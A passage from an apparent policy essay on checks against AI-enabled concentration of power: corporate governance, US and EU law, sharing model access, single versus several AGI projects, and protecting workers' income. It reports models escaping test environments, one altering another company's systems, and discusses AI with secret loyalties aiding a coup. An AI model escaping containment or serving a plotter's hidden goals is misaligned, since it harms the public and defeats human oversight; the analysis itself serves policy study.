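Others can also overrule the trustees. Until the listing, a large enough majority of investors could end the arrangement, as Fortune (2026) reported in June. The arrangement's designers intended this as protection against the trustees, and Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the required majority was to grow as the technology became more powerful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that under the new structure the founders and employees can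 overrule the trust together. Some override is sensible, because five trustees whom no one could overrule might become an unaccountable small group themselves. Including employees also means that the founders need their staff's support to overrule the trust. This check on the founders would weaken if AI replaced most of the staff and only a loyal few remained to vote.

OpenAI's crisis in November 2023 showed that formal power may have little effect in practice. The board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and within five days he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board. The staff won because OpenAI could not operate without them. If AI had been doing the research, their threat would have had no force, and the outcome would have depended on whether the AI took instructions from Altman or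 from the board.

### What companies have to do by law

The most relevant American law in force is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, known as SB 53. It requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state and, normally every three months, send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. It also protects employees who work on such risks if they report a serious danger, and requires companies to give them an anonymous way to report it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company like Anthropic, which earned $17 billion in a single quarter.

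SB 53's reporting on internal use is valuable for overseeing automated AI research because it covers models that the public has never seen. Anthropic's August report makes a similar disclosure, mentioning an internal system called Model 2 that the company has no plans to release. But SB 53 defines catastrophic risk mainly by deaths and damage, and doesn't mention seizures of power. It also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so better algorithms could leave some of the strongest models outside the law.

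The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold ten times lower to presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Developers can meet their duties by following a code of practice from July 2025, which asks them to assess the risks, bring in outside evaluators in many cases, report serious incidents and protect their models against insiders as well as hackers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it, but Meta refused. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue. The Act applies to models on the European market, so it may not cover a model that a company in California uses only for its own research. It also exempts AI exclusively for military or national security purposes.

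The commitment that AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 has no legal force. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) gives its formal title as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed it, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The companies promised strong internal controls, an independent auditor to test whether those controls work, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. The commitment's text leaves open turning these steps into law later.

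Trump also spoke of a committee of about ten people to watch over the whole effort. He told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Rivals have a reason to watch a company that is getting ahead, and they understand the technology, but they can't see its internal models. At a company whose founder controls the board, the internal committee that reads the audit would answer to the founder, whom it might need to investigate.

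*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three stronger bills proposed by members of Congress, none of which had passed by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, but a plotter could avoid needing approval by never releasing the model.

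The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would do the most to address the research route. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, with the legal backing that METR lacks, and would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to outsiders. That provision would do little to prevent a coup, because a model that helped its developer with one would be doing what the developer intended. Most of the measures would take 18 months to start, much longer than the four-month burst of progress that Davidson thinks possible.

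### Whether a determined leader could remove the checks

Voluntary checks are easy to weaken. In October 2026 the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin publicly complained that Anthropic had dropped its promise to unilaterally slow down or stop if it could not show that its models were safe enough, and that its separate compliance framework contained nothing binding on internal deployment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports Amodei's reply that the changes were necessary for flexibility and that the company had made many costly decisions for safety, including supporting SB 53. Amodei may be right on both points, but a company with worse intentions could make the same changes and give the same reason.

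Forethought argues that safeguards could substantially reduce the risk of a coup, even though a powerful leader could remove many of them. It thinks many potential plotters may be opportunists. A chief executive might never consider seizing power without advice from an unrestricted model that this is the best way to get what he wants, along with a plan he could plausibly deny. If the company doesn't let him use such a model, the idea may never come up. A leader would need someone else's consent to remove other safeguards. A government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself, and directors who receive regular reports will object if the reports stop.

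This argument is convincing for opportunists. If someone has already decided to seize power, an internal check mainly forces him to act visibly, for example by dismissing the security chief or cancelling an audit. That helps only if outsiders know about the check and can tell when it is gone. The order in which a company automates its work therefore also matters. It would be safer to keep human staff in security and model training even after AI could replace them, because a plotter would then have to remove people who could talk to a journalist. Forethought also wants different human teams to keep controlling different stages of development.

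### Whether oversight could strengthen a head of government

Stronger laws would solve much of this problem, but a president could abuse them. All three bills would give new powers to the Commerce Department, whose head the president can fire at will. A president could have the department block the models of a company that refused to help him and approve the models of one that did. Government evaluators inside a company could also tell him which secret capabilities to ask for. This is a serious drawback because heads of government may be more dangerous than company leaders when the route to power is automated AI research.

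Forethought sees contracts between AI companies and governments as one of the most promising checks, because either side can refuse. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the department responded by designating the company a supply chain risk. The dispute shows that a company can refuse, but also that the government can penalize it for refusing. The government can then buy from a competitor with fewer scruples.

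The danger depends on which powers the overseers receive. Information about a company's internal models gives a president little power if the opposition in Congress, independent auditors and the company's own staff have it too. Forethought recommends sharing this information with legislators from every major party. The power to approve or forbid a model is more dangerous when one person holds it, so Congress could require the regulator to publish its reasons and let courts review its decisions quickly. An emergency would still require a fast decision, and a court case could last longer than the burst of AI progress it concerned.

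Governments also need limits on their own use of AI. Forethought proposes that government AI should never serve a party's interests, that armies should buy from several suppliers, and that nobody should be able to command enough military AI to stage a coup. Important orders would pass through several officers or need approval from several senior officials, and a judge might be able to veto them. These rules address the danger from a head of government more directly than any audit of an AI company, but a president would have to accept them, and an army at war would resent the extra approvals. The best time to pass them is before anyone knows who will be in office when they matter, because every party then has reason to fear that it will be a rival.

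### What the checks do for workers

Few of these checks would slow the diffusion route. An employer can legally replace its staff with AI that has passed every audit, follows its specification and obeys the law. Checks might speed up this replacement, because a bank or hospital will more readily hand over work to a system it trusts. Rules that make AI slower or more expensive would delay it, but only until companies found cheaper ways to comply.

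Disclosure would help more, because legislators who knew what AI could do inside the companies months before it went on sale would have longer to prepare for the loss of jobs and tax revenue. SB 53 doesn't require this, since its reports concern catastrophes, but a legislature could also require companies to report which jobs their internal models can already do.

Law-following AI could also make voting more effective for people who no longer work. Pensioners can rely on their pensions because officials pay them as the law requires. If AI did the officials' work, requiring it to obey the law would stop a minister from quietly withholding the money. The minister would have to persuade the legislature to change the law, and voters could see this happen. The requirement would not help people without work if the owners of the automated firms already had enough influence to get the law they wanted.

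## Sharing access to the most capable AI

Audits and laws restrain whoever has the strongest AI, while sharing access gives other people AI that is about as good. They can then use it to expose a plot, check a company's advice and defend their own systems. A government could require AI companies to sell outsiders every model they use themselves. It could also give equally good tools to legislatures, courts and auditors, or buy its own AI from several suppliers. Companies and governments could spread model weights, computing power or whole AI projects across firms and countries.

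### Selling every model a company uses itself

Cotra suggests requiring AI companies to sell anyone access to any model they use internally. Rivals could then use the leader's automated researchers as soon as the leader did. In the earlier example, a four-month lead grew to three years during the leader's burst of progress. If the rival could rent the same AI researchers from the first day, and had as many chips for experiments, both would speed up together and the gap would stay at four months of ordinary progress.

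A company could obey Cotra's rule and still keep its advantage, for example by charging a price nobody can afford or forbidding customers to use the model for AI research. *Model access for third parties* ranks the ways outsiders could fall behind. The most serious is that a company never releases its best models, followed by late releases and then safeguards that limit only what outsiders can do. Cotra's rule addresses the first two but lets companies sell a more restricted version than the one their staff use.

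Cotra says a third party would have to verify compliance. It would need records of which models the company's staff and AI agents run, to compare with the models the company sells. Researchers change internal models all the time, so the rule would also have to define when a modified model counts as a new one. During a burst of progress, even a month-old version could be far behind the latest one.

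*Could internal model transparency tame the AI race?* argues that giving rivals access to a company's internal models would also slow the race, because the company gains less from automating its research if competitors can use the results. Rivals' safety teams could test the models too. The incentive argument is sound for the leader, but the followers might speed up, since they would get better research tools without developing them.

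### Equal tools for legislatures, courts and auditors

In the Apex story, the president might have saved his proposal if a public institution had had AI good enough to check the council's forecasts. Forethought recommends making a separate decision about who gets access to each dangerous capability.

| Capability | Who should have access |
|---|---|
| Military research | Few users, with several government bodies overseeing them |
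| Finding and exploiting security flaws | People who secure critical systems first, then a wider group |
| AI research | Employees on several teams, and auditors |
| Political and other strategy | Almost everyone or, if that is too dangerous, company staff and directors, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments |

Even the defenders need watching, because a defender who finds a flaw can exploit it instead of fixing it. Forethought would also exclude an AI company's executives from this early group, since they are well placed to insert secret loyalties into its models.

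In practice, public institutions have not always gotten access first. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* that the US cyberdefense agency CISA received full access in June 2026 to Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is exceptionally good at finding security flaws. Private companies had been using it for about two months, and the White House had not yet set clear rules for how the agency should use it.

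*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. This could give the executive branch a head start over Congress and the courts, which are supposed to restrain it. Giving congressional staff from both parties access on the same day as the executive branch would remove that advantage. The staff would also need an independent auditor to compare their version with the company's own, because they can't tell from using a model whether the company has weakened it.

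### Several suppliers for the government

If an army buys all its AI from one company, a secret loyalty in that AI could compromise the whole force. Forethought proposes a "balance of production", in which no supplier provides enough military AI to carry out a coup. AI systems from different companies could also monitor each other in important jobs. Buying drones from three makers doesn't provide this protection if all three design them with the same company's AI, so several AI developers must supply the models that design and pilot the weapons. Auditors who answer to the legislature could check this if every contractor had to record which models it used. Forethought also proposes a remote off-switch that humans control and that works even if the AI is disloyal.

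Even if the contracts are divided equally among ten suppliers, one disloyal supplier would control 10% of the automated force, which Davidson thinks could be enough for a coup if the other 90% did not intervene. The rest of the force, human or automated, therefore also has to be willing to defend the legal government.

A government can also narrow its own choice of suppliers, as the US Department of War did in its dispute with Anthropic, though *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes an uneasy truce since then. A government that drops every supplier that refuses an order may still have several left, but none that would refuse.

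### Spreading weights, chips and projects

When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can run it, and neither the company nor a government can take it back. Customers who use a model over the internet can lose access. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable both models for every customer. Fable 5 did not return worldwide until 1 July. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called this power to cut off access a "kill switch" and wanted the European Union to secure its own AI.

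Nearly all the major Chinese developers publish their models' weights, according to *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (Wheatley, 2026). Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want American companies to do the same. OpenAI released two open-weight models in 2025 but keeps its best models closed, and Anthropic had released none by August 2026. Open weights are a check on a company that raises its prices or cuts off its critics, but a weaker one on a company with a secret lead, because no one can download a model that its developer has never published.

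In *Unbundling AI Openness*, the legal scholars Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2025) point out that openness allows independent oversight, but that it can also help large companies entrench themselves and save adversaries years of work. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) suggest a compromise in *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models*. Large developers would have to publish small models trained in a similar way to their best ones. Outsiders could study these for safety problems without getting AI strong enough to compete with the developers' own.

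Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) suggests a stronger rule. The leader would have to sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute behind its best model. Since effective compute grows about tenfold a year, rivals would be at most about a year of ordinary progress behind. But if the leader progressed at nine times the ordinary pace, it would make a year's progress in about 40 days, so it would have to sell new weights every few weeks. An inspector would also have to measure improvements in algorithms as well as count chips.

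Weights are little use without chips to run them on. NTIA's *Competition, Innovation, Research*, part of a 2024 US government report, notes that Meta expected to own 350,000 advanced chips by the end of that year, while leading universities had hundreds. It describes the effect of open weights on the concentration of economic power as uncertain. Governments could spread computing power by building public data centres or paying for researchers' computing time. Inspectors can also check chips more easily than secret algorithms.

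### One copy against a million

Suppose a bookkeeper and a large company use the same model, but the bookkeeper runs one copy around the clock while the company runs a million. A million is the low end of Forethought's range for the largest AI company in 2030.

| Task | One copy | A million copies |
|---|---|---|
| Search 10,000 programs for security flaws, at an hour each | Almost 14 months | One hour, with 990,000 copies to spare |
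| Talk for an hour with each of a million voters | 114 years | One hour |
| Sell work for $1 an hour more than the copy costs to run | $8,760 a year | $8.76 billion a year |

An attacker needs to find only one flaw, so the bookkeeper can't protect all her software herself. But one repair to a program protects everyone who uses it, so her security depends mostly on whether the people who maintain common software can run enough copies of the model. Anthropic has offered $35 million in usage credits to organisations that help secure open-source software, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. For volunteers who maintain widely used programs, such credits may matter as much as permission to use the model.

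In politics, the company's copies can't vote, and a voter can read only one message at a time, so a single trustworthy copy might be enough to check what the company tells her. But one copy could not follow every legislator, challenge every regulation and plan a national campaign at once. Forethought warns in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI strategists could test thousands of plans and constantly look for weak points in opponents and rules. Citizens could pool their copies through a party or a union, but 100,000 members contributing one copy each would still have only a tenth as many as the company.

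The bookkeeper's extra income would probably not last. Her clients can rent the same model, so they have little reason to pay her to run it, and competition would push her $1 an hour towards zero. The company would lose that margin too, but it may own chips, factories and land that continue to earn money.

A million copies of an AI rarely achieve a million times as much as one, because some work has to happen in order and some has to wait for the outside world, but the company's advantage would still be enormous. Forethought's report on coups says that no small group inside an AI company should have much stronger AI research capabilities than everyone else, whether through better models or more computing power. A rule about access therefore needs to cover how much AI people can run as well as which models they can use.

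### What wider access costs

The more people who can use a dangerous capability, the more likely one of them will misuse it. Companies try to prevent this by training models to refuse harmful requests, but Anthropic suspects that no developer can yet make a model that is impossible to trick. Users who have the weights can also retrain the model to remove its restrictions. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) therefore proposes offering the most capable systems only through the developer's servers or under special agreements. Users would have to identify themselves, and the developer would log their use and could revoke their access. Nobody would build systems above a certain level of capability.

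Closed models can also cause harm. Tech Policy Press' *US government's AI risk review should apply to open weight models* describes how Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model from Meta, got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's internal systems. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, also escaped its test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's site. A developer can switch off a closed model for everyone, but it cannot switch off copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

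Closer competition also leaves less time for safety work. In the example without sharing, the leader could stop for four months at the end of its burst to examine its AI and still be level with its rival. If both companies progressed at nine times the ordinary pace and stayed four months of ordinary progress apart, the leader would lose its entire lead by pausing for about two weeks. Cotra acknowledges this problem with trying to keep several companies at the same level, and thinks such a balance would be hard to achieve anyway. Her own rule about selling internal models would have a similar effect if it worked well.

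Small groups would also gain new ways to cause disruption. A few people who could disable an army's communications during a disputed election might need far fewer soldiers to seize power. Sharing access makes the AI company less dangerous, but it also lets more people plot a coup. Whether it lowers the overall risk depends largely on whether defenders can repair their systems before attackers get the same tools.

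### One project or several

These drawbacks are reasons for the opposite policy, merging frontier AI development in the United States and allied countries into one project. Forethought examined the case for a single western project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. With no western rival to race against, the project could spend longer on safety. Pooling chips might also increase its lead over China, giving it time to pause before building the most dangerous systems. Spies would have fewer security systems to attack, and the government could protect the project with its best defences. There would also be fewer chances for someone to build a misaligned AI.

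Each of these advantages is uncertain. China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal the models, or blockading Taiwan to slow its rival down. A merged project might be bureaucratic and slow to innovate. Governments could use regulation to restrain racing between several companies, and competitors have reasons to look for faults in each other's systems. A big enough project might be harder to guard than several small ones because it would have so many people and buildings.

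Developing the most capable AI in a single project could dangerously concentrate power. The project would have no competitors to take its customers if it kept its best AI to itself, few outsiders would have the expertise to detect a secret loyalty in its AI, and it would work closely with the president. A legislature could require the project to let several companies adapt and sell its models, and forbid it from lobbying or investing in media. But a project with overwhelming power might ignore these rules. A competitive market encourages companies to share their best AI even without such rules, because customers have a reason to leave a company that refuses to sell it.

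Forethought tentatively concludes that centralisation would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it could concentrate power, but stresses that it could easily be wrong. It puts the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. Someone who thinks that risk is much higher could accept the rest of its reasoning and still prefer a single project, particularly if several companies could not protect their models from theft.

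Some people expect a merger anyway, because frontier models keep getting more expensive. Forethought replies that a market has room for two developers if its total revenue is more than twice the cost of developing a model. If total revenue is 100 and each developer spends 40, each can take in 50 and make a profit. The forecast of a natural monopoly therefore depends on how fast revenue grows as well as how fast costs rise.

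If a government did create a single project, it could limit the project to initial training and safety tests, and require it to share models nearly as good as its best with private companies. In its report on coups, Forethought suggests the legislature could approve senior appointments and allied countries could help oversee the project. It mentions the wartime Quebec Agreement, which set up a joint American, British and Canadian committee to manage the development of nuclear weapons. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) explores a project that several countries would run together. Such a project would be harder for one president to capture, but its members would have to agree on who could use the AI and how much.

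### Staged and trusted access

Companies have already tried a compromise in which vetted defenders get a dangerous model before the public does. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing because it considered its model Mythos Preview too dangerous to release widely. It gave the model to partners such as Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations, so they could repair important software first.

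By June, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic then added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, many of which ran or supplied power, water, health care and communications. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access. Anthropic said that checking, reporting and repairing flaws had become the bottleneck. It expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, which left defenders little time to make repairs.

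OpenAI was less selective. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that it would expand access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, with identity checks and stricter vetting for the most permissive model. The company wanted objective criteria because it did not think anyone should centrally decide who may defend themselves. This approach reaches small organisations that would never be on a list of critical partners, but it gives impostors more opportunities to gain access.

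Anthropic and OpenAI both gained power by choosing who got access to their models. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* had earlier suggested that AI developers could let a neutral third party decide which uses to permit. The third party could publish its criteria and hear appeals, which would matter most to a newspaper or opposition party that the developer had reason to refuse.

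Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that in October the company replaced its arrangements with three levels of access. Under the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, individuals can apply only for the lowest level. The US government helps review organisations for the highest level, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw anyone's access. Government involvement limits the company's discretion, but it could also let a president influence which foreign institutions, or critics at home, can defend themselves with the best AI.

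These programmes protect against one important route to a coup, because a company would find it harder to hack an army or a bank whose defenders had used an equally good model. They do much less to narrow the capability gap, since they give access for security work, not for developing rival AI. A company could run a generous programme for defenders while its internal research moved years ahead.

### Cheaper AI without new bargaining power

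When power concentrates through automated AI research, sharing access is one of the few measures that directly reduce the leader's advantage. It works best if rivals and overseers get access to the leader's AI, and enough chips to use it, while they can still catch up.

On the diffusion route, sharing access may speed up job losses, because employers would get new models months sooner and competition would make the models cheaper. Consumers would gain from lower prices, and the owners of AI companies might earn less. But the right to rent a model would not give an income to someone who had lost her job, or make a government act on her vote.

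AI could still help people organise. In the earlier strike example, a one-in-four chance of success made concessions of up to 10 worthwhile. Suppose that better AI doubled that chance, but automation reduced the revenue that depended on work from 80 to 10. The largest concession worth making would fall to 2.5. Even certain success would raise it only to 5, half of what citizens could have won before.

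## Protecting citizens' income and bargaining power

People lose bargaining power when nobody needs their work, and cheaper AI doesn't restore it, so citizens need other protection. Unions and legislatures can keep human workers necessary, for example by limiting which jobs employers may automate. Governments can use taxes, public funds or shares to provide income to people whom employers no longer need. They can also protect citizens' political voice, so that people can still influence decisions by voting when strikes no longer work. Keeping workers necessary preserves their bargaining power but makes goods and services more expensive. Providing income is cheaper, but it leaves people dependent on whoever pays.

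### Bargaining over automation

In 2026, the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA won unusually detailed limits on automation in a four-year contract with the studios and streaming services. Members ratified it with 91.4% in favour, according to Screen Daily. The Associated Press (2026) reported that producers may use an AI performer only if it brings "significant additional value" over a live actor or a digital copy of one. Martin Cid Magazine adds that studios must overwhelmingly use human actors. Disputes go to arbitration, where damages can exceed what a human actor would have earned.

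High damages can make automation unprofitable even when AI is cheap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an actor costs $100,000, an AI performer costs $20,000, and arbitrators award $150,000 for each violation. A studio that breaks the rule saves $80,000, so it profits on average only if the union wins fewer than 53% of cases. If AI became free, the saving would rise to $100,000, and the union would have to win two-thirds of cases to deter the studio.

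In return, the union gave up some of its leverage. RedShark News reports that the union will get notice and a right to bargain if studios start using synthetic actors on a large scale, but that it can't strike over AI until 2030. The employers' top priority had been a longer period without strikes. This may be a good bargain if actors' leverage is going to fall anyway, because the union got written terms while a strike could still hurt the studios. But if studios can make popular films without actors by 2030, the union will have little to withhold when it negotiates the next contract.

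Other unions have won less or are still negotiating. Hollywood's writers ratified a four-year deal in April with notably weaker safeguards, according to RedShark News. The Labor Heritage Foundation's *Book Workers Ratify New Contract With Artificial Intelligence Protection Clause* describes a stricter rule in a contract covering seven people at a bookshop in Washington, D.C., where AI may enhance employees' work but not replace it. The health care provider Kaiser Permanente has agreed to give workers a say in its decisions about AI, according to MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente's AI labor deal*. Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026) reports that two unions brought AI clauses into contract talks in October, but that an arbitration ruling showed employers were resisting.

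Only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, part of a series it is producing with the AFL-CIO union federation's technology institute, therefore recommends federal policies that would give workers more power to bargain over AI. Better labor law would help staff at existing firms, but it would do little about a new firm that starts with AI and few staff, because there would be hardly anyone to form a union.

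### Reserving decisions for people

Legislatures can also reserve certain decisions for humans. Drago and Laine want to ban AI systems from owning assets or shares and from serving as company executives or directors. They admit that this sounds silly now, but they want the principle in law before AI is good enough that companies are tempted to give it these roles. Such a ban is valuable politically, though it would save few jobs. A human director, judge or officer can refuse to approve something, so a plotter has to persuade or replace that person.

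Reserving a role for a human does little if that person can't really decide. An official who must approve 500 AI decisions in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each, so she will approve nearly all of them. A useful rule would also give her enough time, the relevant information and protection from dismissal. Dorrell reports that the economist Daniel Susskind thinks people may feel morally obliged to keep humans involved in medicine and politics, but that this feeling could change as AI improves. A law would preserve the role for longer than habit alone, though a legislature could repeal it if that feeling changed.

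### Technology and taxes that favour workers

Employers will keep workers for longer if AI makes workers more productive instead of doing their whole job. Drago and Laine compare AI to laptops, which companies bought for their analysts because a laptop couldn't do an analyst's work by itself. They want developers to build more tools that search, predict or advise while a person sets the goal and handles exceptions. Small businesses could adapt models to their local knowledge and keep control of the data. Price also matters, because an AI system that costs $20,000 a year is a cheap replacement for a skilled employee but too expensive for most employees to rent so they can work for themselves.

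Carvalho describes a similar proposal by Acemoglu and Simon Johnson called "machine usefulness". In April 2025 Drago and Laine thought such tools would keep people competitive for at least a few years, though not forever. METR's later finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled is a reason to expect a shorter period. Drago and Laine also concede that good tools may help the most talented people most and widen inequality. They argue that even then a state would have a reason to educate everyone, since it can't know in advance who will be exceptional.

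American taxes currently encourage employers to automate. Dorrell cites Acemoglu's estimate that they add around 25% to the cost of labor but only about 5% to the cost of software and equipment. Suppose a worker costs $80,000 before tax and software that does the same job costs $90,000. After tax, the worker costs $100,000 and the software $94,500, so the firm automates the job even though the worker is cheaper before tax. If both rates were 15%, the worker would cost $92,000 and the software $103,500, and the firm would keep the worker. Equal taxes would therefore prevent some wasteful automation, but they wouldn't save the job once the software's price fell to $20,000.

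### Bargaining over data

People whose labor AI can replace may still have information that AI companies want. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) propose in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* that journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users pool their information and bargain over it together. Anyone can copy information almost for free, so competition pushes its price towards zero. An individual also has almost no bargaining power, because a company loses little when one person's data is missing.

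Vincent and colleagues propose that people hand control of their data to an organisation they trust, such as a guild, a union or a public data trust. The organisation would negotiate payment, limits on how companies may use the data, and reports on what they do with it. Members would also try to stop companies from collecting the same data elsewhere without permission. Researchers would develop better ways to estimate how much a given set of data improves a model, so that the organisation could recognise a fair offer. Vincent and colleagues also want competition authorities to create a "safe harbor", an assurance that such joint bargaining doesn't break antitrust law. They consider the legal uncertainty perhaps the most basic obstacle.

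Suppose a million patients hold medical records that would earn an AI company $500 million. If one patient refuses to share, the company loses almost nothing, but if all of them bargain together, the company could pay each patient up to $500 without losing money. If it could get 90% of the benefit from simulated records or from patients abroad, it would pay at most $50 each.

Vincent and colleagues don't estimate how long this leverage would last. It doesn't extend to most data that companies have already copied, so it depends on how much new data they need from people. A novelist's old books have probably lost most of their bargaining value, but a hospital produces new information every day. The leverage could last for decades where AI depends on current facts about people, but it would end quickly where AI can run its own experiments or learn from data it generates. An organisation could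 also keep some data secret and use it to test models, since companies can't train a model to pass a test they have never seen. Because $50 a year would not replace a wage, data bargaining is most useful as a supplement to labor leverage.

### Taxing AI and its owners

Amodei thinks that if AI permanently reduces the demand for labor, a significant fraction of workers will probably need long-term income support, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). He suggests a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone), which governments could fund by taxing relevant companies or raising the tax on capital gains.

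A robot tax, which Bill Gates proposed in 2017, would instead charge a company for automating a person's job. This would slow automation as well as raise money, but officials would have to decide what counts as a robot and whether one caused a dismissal. Because of this difficulty, a tax researcher who commented on Dorrell's article calls such taxes among the worst options in most scenarios. A new company that never employed anyone might not owe the tax.

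Taxes on profits and capital gains have problems too. Dorrell points out that companies can shift their profits to tax havens, and that rich shareholders can borrow against their shares instead of selling them and paying tax. Dorrell also cites economists at the International Monetary Fund who modelled a 15% tax on capital income in the United Kingdom. They found that inequality would fall and many households would have higher incomes, but the total income lost would be more than twice the revenue raised. That is a large loss to accept in order to replace wages, but it might be worthwhile if the alternative is mass poverty, especially since growth from AI could make the whole economy much larger.

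### Public funds and dividends

A government can also own part of the economy and use the income to support its citizens. Norway's oil fund was worth over $1.7 trillion in early 2025, according to Drago and Laine, or more than $300,000 per person. The government aims to spend about 3% of the fund a year, or roughly $9,000 per person, through the ordinary budget rather than through payments to individuals.

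Alaska pays its residents an annual dividend from its oil fund. The first dividend, in 1982, was $1,000, and the 2025 dividend was also $1,000, although prices had more than tripled. In 2016, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for that year's dividend, reducing it to $1,022. The state's supreme court upheld the veto in 2017. Alaska's constitution protects the fund's principal, but the governor and the legislature decide each year how much residents receive.

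In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would impose a one-time tax on AI companies with annual sales above $200 million. The companies would pay the tax with half their shares. The text published by his office also taxes shares that companies issue later, which would make it harder to dilute the public's stake. McNeal (2026), in *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*, reports an estimate that the fund would be worth about $7 trillion, or roughly $20,000 per American. Everyone would initially receive about $1,000 a year.

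That dividend looks optimistic. The bill would let Congress spend 5% of the fund's value each year, or $350 billion. Payments of $1,000 each would use nearly all of that, leaving little for the housing, education and health care that Sanders also wants to fund. The fund could not sell shares, so the money would have to come from company dividends. Because the fund would own only half the shares, the companies would have to pay out about $700 billion a year in total. Roll Call reports that Sanders acknowledged that many AI firms weren't profitable.

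President Trump has discussed voluntary stakes instead. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion. That is a large sum for a government programme, but only enough for a one-time payment of about $175 per American. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI was in early talks about a deal. According to eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*, officials had considered placing shares in a national fund or in "Trump Accounts", individual investment accounts for children.

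OpenAI had earlier proposed a public wealth fund, robot taxes, citizen dividends and safety nets that expand automatically, as The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) reported. By June it had received more than 400 responses and was choosing researchers to fund, according to OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). Amodei has also suggested universal capital accounts, which would give everyone investments of their own.

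None of these American proposals had become law by early December. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) says that no details of the White House's ideas were public as of July, and that companies or their shareholders might challenge Sanders's bill as unconstitutional. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so Sanders would have to reintroduce it. The United Kingdom started a £500 million AI fund in 2026, but it is meant to support British start-ups and reduce dependence on foreign AI, not to pay citizens.

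### Who could cancel the payments

If the people who provide a benefit no longer need its recipients, they can withdraw it. This is the commitment problem again, and generous payments don't solve it. Carvalho expects political and economic elites to lose their incentive to support a universal basic income once they no longer depend on the rest of the population. The way a government provides the money can at least make it harder to take away.

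| Protection | Who could cancel it | How | Who could resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly transfer | A majority in the legislature, or an executive with a veto | Cut the budget, tighten the conditions or let inflation shrink the payment | Voters at the next election |
| Constitutional right to an income | A majority large enough to amend the constitution, the highest court, or a government that ignores both | Repeal the right, interpret it narrowly or refuse to pay | Independent judges, and officials who obey them |
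| Directly owned assets | A legislature, the people who control the companies, or a government that uses force | Tax or seize the assets, dilute small shareholders or stop paying dividends | Courts, and richer owners of the same assets |

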